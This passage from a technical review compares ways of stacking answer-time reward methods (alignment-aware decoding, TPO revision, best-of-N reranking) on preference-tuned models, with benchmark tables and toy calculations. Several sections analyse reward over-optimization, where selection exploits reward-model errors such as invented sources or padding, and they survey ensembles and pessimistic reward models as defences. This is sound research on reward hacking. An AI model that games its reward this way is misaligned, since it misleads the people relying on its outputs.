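| **DPO model, EFT** | 70.8% | 1513 |
| **Reference model, greedy** | 71.7% | 1436 |
| **DPO model, best-of-2** | 73.5% | 1416 |

AAD came first, with an Elo rating of 1610, but its lead over greedy DPO is uncertain. If the judgments were spread evenly over the ten possible pairings of five systems, about 50 compared AAD with greedy DPO, and the margin of error on the win rate is around 14 percentage points. Even if every judgment had involved AAD, the margin would be almost 9 points, as large as the lead.

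Surprisingly, best-of-2 ranked last, below even the reference model without preference tuning. The oracle had scored it above greedy DPO for the same model (9.04 against 8.45). But for both Qwen models on Skywork, the oracle also scored best-of-2 below greedy DPO, and for the smaller one, it scored best-of-2 below the reference model too.

On Skywork with the 0.6B Qwen model, best-of-2 scored 1.45 points below greedy decoding, but this does not show that reranking damages a DPO model. Best-of-2 samples its candidates, and sampling lowers output quality, particularly in small models. Choosing the better of only two candidates may not make up for that loss. The picker agreed with 78% of held-out preference labels, so its choices probably helped. If so, a single random sample would have scored even lower.

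For three data sets, the paper also plots a fairer baseline, a random choice among N samples, alongside best-of-N with either the picker or the oracle as selector. On Skywork, best-of-4 matched AAD but used about twice the compute. On Argilla and Nectar, best-of-N did not match AAD even with 50 samples, which suggests that AAD produces answers the DPO model would rarely sample.

AAD and greedy DPO are both deterministic and differ only in how they choose the token, so sampling cannot distort the comparison between them.

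### How far to trust the log-ratio

AAD strongly optimizes the implicit reward, so its results depend on how good that reward is. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained DPO models and ordinary reward models on the same preferences, using Gemma and Mistral models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the same source, the two kinds of reward were about equally accurate at identifying the preferred response. On data from other sources, the ordinary reward model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by up to 7 points.

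In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced the gap to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the whole text, which tends to be similar for sentences with the same meaning. The implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of the specific tokens, so raising it for one response can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. Across six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, implicit rewards were less robust than ordinary reward models to paraphrased or translated responses, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

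That weakness is a problem for AAD because AAD works by choosing between wordings. An ordinary reward model that reranks complete answers would be less affected.

Another of Razin and colleagues' experiments supports the basic idea behind AAD. They trained a small model on pairs of routes through a graph, where the preferred route visited every point exactly once and returned to the start. The model's implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model never generated a correct route itself. A tuned model's log-ratios can therefore contain information that its answers don't show. In that task, however, one would use this information to check finished candidates, because picking tokens by their ratio doesn't guarantee completing a route.

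The log-ratios carry more information early in a response than late. At each position in the text, *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after repeated DPO and those of its SFT version. The divergence was high at the start and then fell sharply. Generating the opening with the DPO model and the rest with the reference model gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than mixing the two models throughout.

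The later tokens still matter, because a good opening commits both models to a similar continuation. But where the two models almost agree, AAD still picks the largest ratio, and noise may determine the choice. The appendix of *Alignment-Aware Decoding* describes a possible remedy, which is to use the ratio only where the next token is uncertain. In a beam search over the log-ratios, this prevented the rapid drop in scores that otherwise occurred as the number of beams grew.

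Models tuned with PPO are a harder case. The experimenters trained Llama models with PPO against the picker reward model and decoded them in the same four ways:

| | Argilla | Nectar | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Greedy** | 2.09 | 1.79 | 7.22 |
| **Best-of-2** | 2.51 | 2.35 | 10.40 |
| **EFT** | 3.33 | 2.49 | 3.48 |
| **AAD** | 4.46 | 2.68 | 3.02 |

AAD was best on Argilla and Nectar and worst on Skywork, where it scored less than half as high as greedy decoding. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* attributes the mixed results to PPO optimizing an external reward directly, which doesn't preserve the probability gap that AAD relies on. This can't be the full explanation, because PPO and DPO aim at the same optimum and an ideal PPO model would have exactly the same log-ratios as an ideal DPO model. EFT also did poorly on Skywork, so the problem there is probably in the log-ratios themselves and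 not in how AAD uses them. Best-of-2 improved all three PPO models, even though it picked responses using the reward model they had been trained against.

### Training on AAD's own answers

If AAD's answers are better than the DPO model's, a developer can train a model on them and then return to ordinary decoding, which avoids the second forward pass. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* builds preference pairs without new human or machine labels, using an AAD answer as the chosen response and an ordinary sample from the DPO model as the rejected one. The experimenters ran DPO on these pairs from two starting points, the SFT model and the existing DPO model. For another round, they kept the rejected responses, generated new chosen ones by applying AAD to the newly trained model, and started again from the SFT model.

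The table gives win rates against the original DPO model, with both models using the same decoder. The original model was trained on 10% of UltraFeedback or 5% of Argilla.

| | UltraFeedback, greedy | UltraFeedback, AAD | Argilla, greedy | Argilla, AAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One round, weaker version** | 57.6% | 61.8% | 52.1% | 32.8% |
| **One round, stronger version** | 62.0% | 72.9% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
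| **Two rounds** | 49.9% | 36.7% | 38.4% | 14.9% |

One round improved greedy decoding in all four cases, but a second round erased the gain or left performance worse than before the first. The paper's main text and appendix give different starting points for the stronger version, so the results don't show which one a developer should use.

In the main experiment, this kind of training on 10% of the labels came close to the score of a model trained on all of them. AAD's win rate over best-of-2 started at 72.8% and shrank with each round, as we would expect if training moves the decoder's gain into the weights. The failure of the extra round on UltraFeedback and Argilla also makes sense, because each round pushes the model further along its own log-ratios, including their errors, and no outside signal corrects them.

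Lin and colleagues' study suggests that correcting the tuned model with a separate reward model is worthwhile. They ran two more rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, labeling new responses with either the model's implicit reward or a separate reward model trained on the same preferences. The length-controlled win rate rose from 10.1% to 11.1% with the implicit reward and to 13.9% with the separate reward model.

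### REAR: a log-ratio from the prompt

A log-ratio doesn't have to come from two models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, get one from a single model by running it with and without a written preference, such as a user's remark that they dislike games. The score of a response y is

log π(y | question) + λ · log[π(y | question and preference) / π(y | question)]

At λ = 1, this score is the model's ordinary log-probability with the preference in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues use λ = 20, which strongly favors responses that the preference makes more likely. They either score 16 complete samples and keep the best, or apply the score line by line in a tree search. Scoring a finished response takes one extra forward pass. The method needs no reference model, so it also works when the SFT checkpoint is unavailable.

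Zhang and colleagues tested REAR only on models that had already been post-trained, mainly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On questions with a stated user preference, the Qwen model's score rose from 67.0 with greedy decoding to 74.1 with best-of-16 and 77.7 with tree search. The Llama model's score rose from 74.6 to 78.4 and 86.4, respectively. REAR can therefore improve tuned models, at least at following a stated preference. The study has no matching results from before preference tuning, so it doesn't show how much the gains from REAR overlap with those from tuning.

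REAR's reward is also narrower than DPO's because it measures only how well a response fits one instruction. The judge's helpfulness ratings fell as λ increased. When selecting the best of 16 Qwen responses, REAR beat an 8-billion-parameter reward model on three of four preference tasks, but these tasks test exactly what REAR measures.

The method can serve other purposes if the written preference describes good work on the task. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.6% with greedy decoding. It scored 82.6% with best-of-16 and a prompt to act as a rigorous mathematician and double-check the result. Some of that gain may come from the prompt, which the greedy baseline did not receive. With a preference for acting as a creative fiction writer, best-of-16 scored 74.8%, so drawing 16 samples barely helped without a relevant preference to select them by.

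## Repeated revision under a reward model

The remaining way to use a reward at answer time is to have the model revise a finished draft. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, TPO, which uses the reward model's scores to prompt written criticism.

### How TPO works

For each query, TPO runs this loop:

1. The model writes N responses, a reward model scores them, and the program stores them all.
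2. The program picks the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses in the store.
3. The model reads the query and both responses, and writes a critique explaining why one beat the other.
4. The model turns the critique into instructions for improving the better response.
5. The model follows the instructions to write N new responses, which the reward model scores and the program adds to the store.
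6. After repeating steps 2 to 5 up to D times, the program returns the highest-scoring response from any round.

The benchmark tests mostly use N = 5 and D = 2, which means 15 responses, two critiques and two sets of instructions per query. The reward model supplies only numerical scores, so the language model has to infer the reasons behind them.

In one of the paper's examples, the query is how to get water in the desert. The reward model scored a list of five methods higher than a single sentence. The critique praised the list for its detail, and the instructions were to include real cases, limitations, practical tips and sources. The revised answer added Bedouin wells, fog nets in the Atacama and a suggestion to use water-efficient appliances.

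Another query is a request for AI tools for 2D animation. The revision grouped the tools and added prices, but it still listed Pencil2D and Krita without naming an AI feature in either. Neither the critique nor the instructions had mentioned this problem, and revision can only reliably fix faults that the model detects.

### Gains from tuned and untuned models

Li and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 70B (2024). The first had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained the second from the first with DPO, using a reward model called FsfairX to choose the best and worst of five sampled responses per prompt. The third was Meta's own Instruct version. FsfairX also guided TPO, except in a second test of the SFT model, which used the Tulu 3 reward model instead. They also tested a smaller tuned model, Mistral Small Instruct.

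In the table, XSTest measures whether a model refuses unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems.

| | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | XSTest | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SFT** | 27.8 | 16.8 | 44.1 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| **SFT + TPO (FsfairX)** | 33.0 | 40.5 | 69.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| **SFT + TPO (Tulu 3)** | 33.2 | 39.5 | 70.5 | 89.8 | 70.0 |
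| **DPO** | 32.3 | 23.1 | 50.4 | 89.8 | 63.4 |
| **Instruct** | 36.9 | 34.9 | 59.0 | 88.7 | 66.4 |
| **Instruct + TPO (FsfairX)** | 39.1 | 48.5 | 69.5 | 89.6 | 71.6 |
| **Mistral Small** | 45.7 | 38.5 | 53.8 | 87.1 | 57.6 |
| **Mistral Small + TPO (FsfairX)** | 53.4 | 60.5 | 72.2 | 90.7 | 62.2 |

With FsfairX as the guide, the Instruct model gained 35% to 57% as many points as the SFT model on each of the five measures. It also gained less in log-odds. On Arena-Hard, for example, TPO multiplied the SFT model's odds of winning by 2.9 and the Instruct model's by 1.6. The differences between the two models' gains are clearly larger than the margin of error only on Arena-Hard and the raw AlpacaEval win rate, neither of which corrects for length.

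TPO nearly eliminated the advantage that the Instruct model's earlier training had given it over the SFT model on Arena-Hard and MATH-500. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the Instruct model kept 6 points of its 9-point lead. But Mistral Small, which was also already tuned, gained 7.7 points on that measure, more than the SFT model did.

The Instruct model is an imperfect stand-in for a DPO model, because Meta didn't train it from this SFT checkpoint. The DPO version would have been the right comparison, but Li and colleagues used it only as a baseline and published no benchmark scores for it after TPO. The experiment therefore does not measure how much TPO improves a DPO model.

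The same reward model was used in training the DPO model and in revising the SFT model's answers with TPO. The SFT model with TPO beat the DPO model on every measure, but its lead was only 0.7 points on the length-controlled win rate, compared with 17.4 on the raw win rate. The SFT model's raw win rate was also below its length-controlled rate before revision and above it afterwards, so TPO probably made the answers much longer.

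Li and colleagues also tracked the average reward of the responses in each round. Within two rounds, the SFT model scored as high as or higher than both tuned versions under either reward model. Both the tuned and untuned models made most of their improvement in the first round.

### Rewriting a DPO model's answers

In *DiffPO*, Chen, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested revision on two versions of Llama 3 8B, each with and without DPO training. Their reviser is a separate 9-billion-parameter model that takes a finished answer and predicts a better one in parallel, without writing a critique. They trained it on sets of six responses ranked by a reward model, with the best response as the target.

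| Starting model | Length-controlled win rate before | After | Gain | Gain in raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SFT** | 22.1 | 49.7 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| **SFT + DPO** | 29.8 | 54.3 | 24.5 | 22.7 |
| **Instruct** | 36.8 | 55.8 | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| **Instruct + DPO** | 47.2 | 58.6 | 11.4 | 10.0 |

Revision improved both DPO models, and DPO with revision beat revision alone. For both pairs, the combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains, on the raw and length-controlled measures and in log-odds. For the SFT pair, the length-controlled difference is small enough to be noise. In the same study, best-of-4 also helped the Instruct model less than the SFT model.

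However, much of this overlap may come from the reviser replacing the original answer with its own. Chen and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter reviser, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct. It raised the SFT model's length-controlled win rate to 36.2%, while the Instruct model scored 36.4% with the reviser and 36.8% without it. Both revised scores are about the same as that of the model the reviser was trained from. These results show that revision can add to DPO, but they are a poor guide to how much TPO would add, because a TPO model revises its own answers.

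### What revision adds to selection

TPO involves a good deal of selection, since it returns the best of 15 responses and starts every revision from the best response so far. Starting from the best response can also explain why the first round helps most. If the model ignored the instructions and copied the best of its first five responses, and rewards were normally distributed, the average reward would rise by 1.16 standard deviations in the first round and then stay there. A large first gain followed by small ones is therefore weak evidence that the model is revising well.

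Li and colleagues used two baselines that help separate revision from selection. The first also revises the best stored response but never shows the model the worst one, so any advantage of TPO comes from the comparison. On the SFT model, both methods improved with each round, and TPO was further ahead from the second round on. On the tuned models, this baseline added little while TPO still helped. A tuned model may already write about as well as it can by its own judgment, in which case it needs the reward model's ranking to identify what to change.

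The second baseline is best-of-N with more samples than TPO. GPT-4 compared the answers on randomly chosen prompts from three data sets, and Li and colleagues give the results for each data set in their conference slides. The third data set, HH-RLHF, consists of conversations that test helpfulness and harmlessness.

| TPO's win rate | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | HH-RLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
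| **Against best-of-30** | 61.0% | 60.3% | 74.2% | 65.2% |
| **Against best-of-60** | 59.3% | 53.5% | 59.7% | 57.5% |

If each data set supplied 100 prompts, the margin of error is about 10 points for a single result and 6 for an average across data sets. TPO's average lead over best-of-60 is then slightly larger than the margin, but its lead on any one data set is not clearly larger.

If TPO were equivalent to best-of-M and the judge always agreed with the reward model, TPO would beat best-of-30 with probability M/(M + 30). A 65.2% win rate therefore implies an M of about 56, and the result against best-of-60 implies about 81. On these assumptions, TPO's 15 responses are equivalent to between 56 and 81 ordinary samples. Disagreement between the judge and the reward model would make this estimate too low, while a judge that favors long answers would make it too high. The results aren't broken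 down by starting model, so they don't show whether revision keeps this advantage after DPO.

Adding rounds used samples more efficiently than adding responses per round. On HH-RLHF, four rounds with N = 5 reached about the same reward as two rounds with N = 15, using 25 responses instead of 45. Sampling in sequence may also have a theoretical advantage. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) proves a minimum number of samples for methods that draw them all at once, and a separate minimum for methods that can use earlier scores to choose what to try next.

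Li and colleagues also measured the spread of rewards across five responses per prompt. Selection depends on this spread, which was smaller for the DPO and Instruct models than for the SFT model. This is direct evidence for an effect that the studies of output diversity supported only indirectly. TPO narrowed the spread further in both tuned and untuned models.

Revision without a reward model looks much weaker. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested reasoning models on 30 competition mathematics problems. Combining independent attempts worked better than revising in sequence. Within the sequences, the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find and fix problems in its solution, so self-criticism was less useful than trying again, at least on problems with a single correct answer.

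### The cost of revising every answer

Li and colleagues estimate that TPO uses 9.3 PFLOPs (quadrillion floating-point operations) per query, and that training the DPO model took 72,840 PFLOPs. One query thus uses about 0.013% as much compute as the training, and TPO's total compute exceeds that of training after about 7,800 queries. Combining the two methods requires both the compute for DPO training and the compute for TPO on each query.

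Tuning can still reduce the amount of revision needed. With five rounds and N = 20, the SFT model reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.8% after generating 120 responses per query, while the Instruct model reached 39.1% with 15. However, the larger search gave the SFT model a higher raw win rate (55.7% against 48.5%) and Arena-Hard score (77.5% against 69.5%).

TPO is also slow. Best-of-N can write all its responses at the same time, but TPO writes first drafts and then, in each round, a critique, instructions and revisions, so two rounds take seven steps in sequence. In *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) timed TPO on long answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An ordinary answer took 8 seconds, two rounds of TPO took 90 and four rounds took 148. They had removed the library that the original code uses to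 speed up generation, so a production system should be faster.

### When the model cannot use the criticism

TPO depends on the model's ability to write a sensible critique and act on it. When Li and colleagues tried TPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with HH-RLHF prompts, the average reward fell as the rounds went on. The final answer's reward cannot fall below that of the best first draft, because the program keeps every draft. For a model this weak, TPO can therefore end up as best-of-5 with extra computation. Li and colleagues suggest that training small models to write and follow critiques might help.

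The same 8B model did better at translating Chinese fiction. Wang and colleagues ran four rounds of TPO with three responses per round, using a reward model trained on translation preferences. The scores come from a separate automatic measure of translation quality.

| | Into English | Into Russian | Into German |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instruct** | 84.4 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| **Instruct + best-of-60** | 91.0 | 84.9 | 82.7 |
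| **Instruct + TPO** | 88.8 | 92.6 | 87.7 |
| **Instruct + DPO** | 90.2 | 82.2 | 93.5 |

TPO beat best-of-60 in two of the three languages, though in German both scored below the original model. Criticizing a translation may be easier than criticizing open conversation because there is a source text to check against. In programming, where the reward was the share of tests passed, TPO solved 48% of problems after four rounds and gained little from later rounds. Wang and colleagues were testing a competing method, so they had less reason to tune TPO carefully. They also didn't apply TPO to their DPO model.

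*Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison of starting points using compressed versions of the 70B Llama models. Three rounds of TPO raised the SFT model's length-controlled win rate from 3.0% to 18.0%, above the DPO model's 9.5% but below the Instruct model's 21.7%. On a newer version of Arena-Hard, TPO scored 6.0%, slightly below DPO's 6.3%. All the starting scores were far below those in the original study, so this is only a loose replication.

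They also ran five rounds of TPO on gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The length-controlled win rate rose slightly, from 61.6% to 63.9%, as did the Arena-Hard score, from 72.5% to 75.2%, but MATH-500 accuracy fell from 96% to 95%. The average reward on HH-RLHF fell from 1.63 to 1.44, which is odd for a method that returns the highest-scoring response it has generated. The baseline may have used different sampling settings.

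Mo and colleagues' own method gives the model several high-scoring drafts and asks it to combine their strengths. It raised gpt-oss-20b's Arena-Hard score to 82.8%, so revision could improve a heavily tuned model more than TPO had. Among the compressed Llama models, the Instruct version gained less than the SFT version in length-controlled win rate (4.8 points against 15.6) but more on MATH-500 (14.0 against 6.2). The overlap between the gains from tuning and revision therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

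## Optimizing the same reward twice

About a year and a half before DPO appeared, OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) tested using one reward model for both training and selection. The researchers first trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-based web browser by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. They then fitted a reward model to about 16,000 human comparisons of answers and used it for both reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-N selection.

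With the 175-billion-parameter model, people preferred best-of-64 to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. They preferred a single answer from the reinforcement learning model to that same baseline 58% of the time. But reinforcement learning brought hardly any benefit once best-of-N was in use, so Nakano and colleagues left it out of their final system.

Best-of-64 still helped the model tuned with reinforcement learning, but the training was redundant once best-of-64 was used. Suppose the combination was exactly as good as best-of-64 alone. Its odds against the imitation-trained model would then be 2.1 to 1, compared with 1.4 to 1 for reinforcement learning alone. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the combination would beat a single answer from the reinforcement learning model about 61% of the time.

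Nakano and colleagues suggest that both stages optimized the same reward model, which is easy to over-optimize, especially with reinforcement learning. They add that reinforcement learning reduces the model's entropy, so its 64 attempts explore less. The reward model was also trained mainly on answers from the imitation-trained model and its best-of-N versions, so it may have been less reliable on the reinforcement learning model's answers. Best-of-N may also have performed well for reasons specific to the task. For example, 64 attempts can visit many more websites, and the reward model can assess in hindsight which visits were useful.

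The loss of variety and the problem of scoring unfamiliar text also apply to DPO, but the explanation based on a shared reward model applies only in part. PPO scores the model's new answers throughout training and can find the particular errors of one reward model, while DPO trains only on labeled pairs. The shared-reward explanation applies most directly when a reward model chooses those pairs, as PairRM did for Snorkel's model. Even there, reranking with PairRM still helped after three rounds of DPO.

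### The point where more optimization hurts

Gao and colleagues' experiments from 2022 show how the gold reward changes as optimization continues. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They found that these curves fit the gain in gold reward:

best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

Each combination of method and proxy reward model has its own fitted constants a and b. The gain starts at zero, rises while d is small, and eventually falls. It peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger proxy reward models and more preference data reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

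PPO can reach a much higher KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n sampling does. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with open models, in which best-of-12,500 had a KL divergence of about 8.4, while some PPO runs passed 150. A KL divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be too high for the other.

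Suppose that the best-of-N curve also describes a DPO model with best-of-N on top, and take invented constants of a = 1 and b = 0.2. Best-of-16 alone has a KL divergence of 1.8 and gains 0.99, while DPO alone has a KL divergence of 4 and gains 1.20. If the divergences simply added up, the combination would gain 1.25, only 0.05 more than DPO alone. But the total divergence also includes the gain in training reward from reranking, divided by β. With β = 0.1, a reward gain of 0.3 adds another 3, which brings the total to about 9 and cancels the benefit. Gao and colleagues did not fit a curve for such a combination, so the example shows only how a second stage that is harmless by itself could go past the peak.

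### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies from 2024 that established this. Rafailov and colleagues, in a different paper from *From r to Q*, found that DPO and related methods tend to lose more performance as the KL divergence from the reference model grows. They attributed the decline to gaps in the data, because the training loss can raise the probability of responses that no training pair contains. Tang and colleagues found over-optimization both in methods that train on fresh samples from the current model and in those that train on a fixed data set. The fixed-data methods lost more performance, and differences in data coverage and quality could not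 convincingly explain why.

Nguyen and colleagues look for the cause in the DPO loss itself. Write ρ for the log-ratio of the chosen response minus the log-ratio of the rejected one. Near the start of training, when ρ is close to zero, the loss on a pair is approximately

log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8

The middle term pushes the margin up and the last term holds it back. If the current model generated both responses, the gradient of ρ² points on average in the same direction as the gradient of the KL penalty, so the last term acts as a KL penalty. With a fixed data set, this holds only approximately, and only while the model is close to the reference model. In a toy problem with four possible actions, the two gradients were closely aligned for large β but could point in opposing directions for small β, so the restraint is weakest for the models that have moved furthest from the reference model.

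Their remedy weights each training pair by how much more likely the current model is than the reference model to generate the two responses, and it limits extreme weights. They report that this reduces over-optimization, especially at small β, without the extra computation of sampling new responses during training.

A DPO model can bring reward errors into reward-guided decoding even though its training used no separate reward model. A decoder that follows the model's own log-ratios will repeat those errors. A separate reward model will repeat them only to the extent that its mistakes are similar.

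### How a second stage multiplies an error

Suppose a model writes four kinds of response to a prompt. An ordinary answer has a true quality of 0 and a good one has 1. An answer with an invented source and an answer full of padding each have −2. Reward 1 scores all of these correctly except the answer with the invented source, which it scores +2. Reward 2 is wrong only on the padded answer, which it also scores +2.

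Each stage multiplies a response's probability by the exponential of its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The first stage, DPO training, uses reward 1. The table compares using reward 1 again in the second stage with using reward 2.

| | Ordinary | Good | Invented source | Padding | Average reward 1 | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference model** | 70% | 28% | 1% | 1% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
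| **DPO model** | 46% | 50% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| **DPO model, then reward 1** | 21% | 62% | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| **DPO model, then reward 2** | 25% | 74% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The first stage was worthwhile despite the error, because good answers became much more common and invented sources remained rare. Repeating it with the same reward raised the proxy reward again but lowered true quality. Relative to ordinary answers, the two stages together made good answers about 7 times as likely and invented sources about 55 times as likely. When the second stage used reward 2 instead, it corrected the first stage's error, and the first stage had already removed most of the padding that the second would have wrongly favored.

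The danger is clearer in best-of-16 with reward 1, which returns an invented source whenever one appears among the samples. This happens on 15% of attempts with the reference model and 55% with the DPO model. Best-of-16 raises average true quality from 0.24 to 0.55 for the reference model but lowers it from 0.40 to −0.64 for the DPO model. A sample count that worked well before DPO can therefore be far too large afterwards.

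Some scoring errors do less harm than the one in the example. If true quality and the scoring error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, then on average half of the selected response's lead in proxy reward is error, however many samples the model draws. The other half is true quality, which therefore keeps rising with more samples. True quality declines in the example because the error is rare but large enough to put the affected responses at the top of the ranking.

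When quality and reward errors are normally distributed, averaging in a second reward with equally large errors raises the share of a response's lead that reflects real quality from 50% to 67% if the two rewards' errors are independent, but only to 53% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

### How much two rewards can share

Training and selection overlap most when they use the same reward model. Every error in that model then recurs during selection, although moderate reranking can still help, as it did with PairRM.

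When two models share only the preference data, their errors have more room to differ. Both learn from the same labeling mistakes and gaps in the data, but they may extrapolate differently. Coste and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They trained five reward models on the same data, from the same pretrained model and with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determined the order of the data and the starting weights of the part that outputs the score. The models still disagreed about overrated responses often enough for the disagreement to be a useful warning.

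Their experiment may make sharing data look safer than it is. They flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between human annotators, but all five models would learn a systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*'s human study, the picker and the DPO model used the same preference data, and best-of-2 finished last, though its random sampling may have been the cause.

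Similar base models can also lead to shared errors. A DPO model and a reward model trained from the same pretrained model may lack the same knowledge, so the DPO model writes a false claim and the reward model doesn't penalize it. New preference data would not necessarily fix this. But models with a common origin can still disagree in useful ways, as in Coste and colleagues' study, where the language model and all the proxy reward models came from the Pythia family.

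If the judge has the same preferences as the models that labeled the training pairs, the measured win rate can keep rising while true quality falls.

### Making the score harder to exploit

A developer can start by selecting responses with a reward model that was not used in training. Lin and colleagues' results with repeated DPO give some support for this. Labeling new responses with a separate reward model worked better than using the implicit reward, even though both were trained on the same preferences. Training the new reward model on different data would probably reduce the shared errors further, provided that the model is also accurate.

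An ensemble uses several reward models at once. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose one response receives five scores of 2, and another receives 4, 4, 4, 1 and −1. The first response's combined score is 2 under all three rules. The second's is 2.4 using the average, −1 using the lowest score, and 0.28 using a penalty of half the variance. The first response therefore ranks higher under the two conservative rules.

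They tested the rules with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies improved the final gold reward of best-of-12,500 sampling by about 30% when the labels were clean and by about 75% when a quarter were wrong. Neither cautious rule showed any over-optimization, but the plain average did when labels were noisy, because a large enough error in one model can still dominate the average.

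For PPO, the cautious ensemble rules needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. Eisenstein and colleagues are less optimistic, concluding in the title of a 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Instead of combining several models, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, retrain one to be more careful. Their method, PET, lets the reward model choose the best of n responses and then adjusts its weights to minimize

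(average score of its choices − average score of ordinary responses) + c · (loss on the preference data)

The first part lowers the scores of the responses that selection would exploit. The second keeps the scores consistent with the human labels, so a response that the data support can still score highly. The constant c sets the balance between them.

Xu and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and a larger language model compared the summaries with human ones.

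| Win rate against human summaries | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best-of-n, original reward model** | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| **Best-of-n, PET reward model** | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

PET improved the choices at every n. Results with the original reward model had not started to decline by n = 128, so these gains don't come from preventing a decline. DPO scored 38.8% on the same task, about the same as best-of-64 with PET.

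The clearest sign of resistance to over-optimization came from PPO without a KL penalty. The win rate fell to 7.2% at a KL divergence of 193 with the original reward model, but reached 40.8% at a KL divergence of 114 with the PET model. A large KL divergence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become worse, and a developer cannot use it alone to decide when to stop.

PET corrects the errors that appear in a particular model's samples. To protect a second stage, a developer would have to run PET on samples from the DPO model, because that model may make mistakes that the reference model seldom makes.

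### Choosing less aggressively

Other remedies keep the reward model and change how the decoder uses its scores. Soft best-of-N, which picks a response with chances proportional to exp(r/α), will sometimes pass over the highest score. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that for rewards between 0 and 1 its KL divergence from the sampled model is at most

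log[ N / (1 + (N − 1) · exp(−1/α)) ]

With α = 0.5, this is 1.66 for 16 samples and never exceeds 2, whereas ordinary best-of-N has no such ceiling.

Their analysis also explains why harder selection needs a better reward model. They measure the reward model's error by

α · log[ average of exp(squared error/α) ]

For large α, this measure is close to the average squared error, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the largest squared error on any response. If a reward model is off by 1 on one response in a hundred and correct on the rest, the measure is 0.017 at α = 1 but 0.54 at α = 0.1. Aminian and colleagues find, in theory and in experiments, that smoothing helps most when the proxy reward is poor.

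Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add a bonus for being typical. The decoder picks the response with the highest value of

reward + w · average similarity to the sampled responses

A separate model turns each response into a vector, and the similarity between two responses is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. An odd response with a suspiciously high score then needs a larger lead in score to be chosen. The paper also tested a penalty based on KL divergence, which mostly failed to improve on best-of-N. This penalty depends on exact wording, so it can treat "I will" and "I'll" as completely different.

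With up to 128 samples and proxy rewards that correlated only weakly with the gold reward (0.32 to 0.40), the method beat ordinary best-of-N in most settings. The best w ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the task and reward model, but ten examples scored by the gold reward were enough to find a value that beat best-of-N.

This remedy has a weakness on a DPO model because what counts as typical depends on the model that wrote the samples. If DPO has made most of the answers too long, a long answer gets the bonus. Comparing each candidate with samples from the reference model might avoid this but would require running a second model.

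### Is best-of-N itself the problem?

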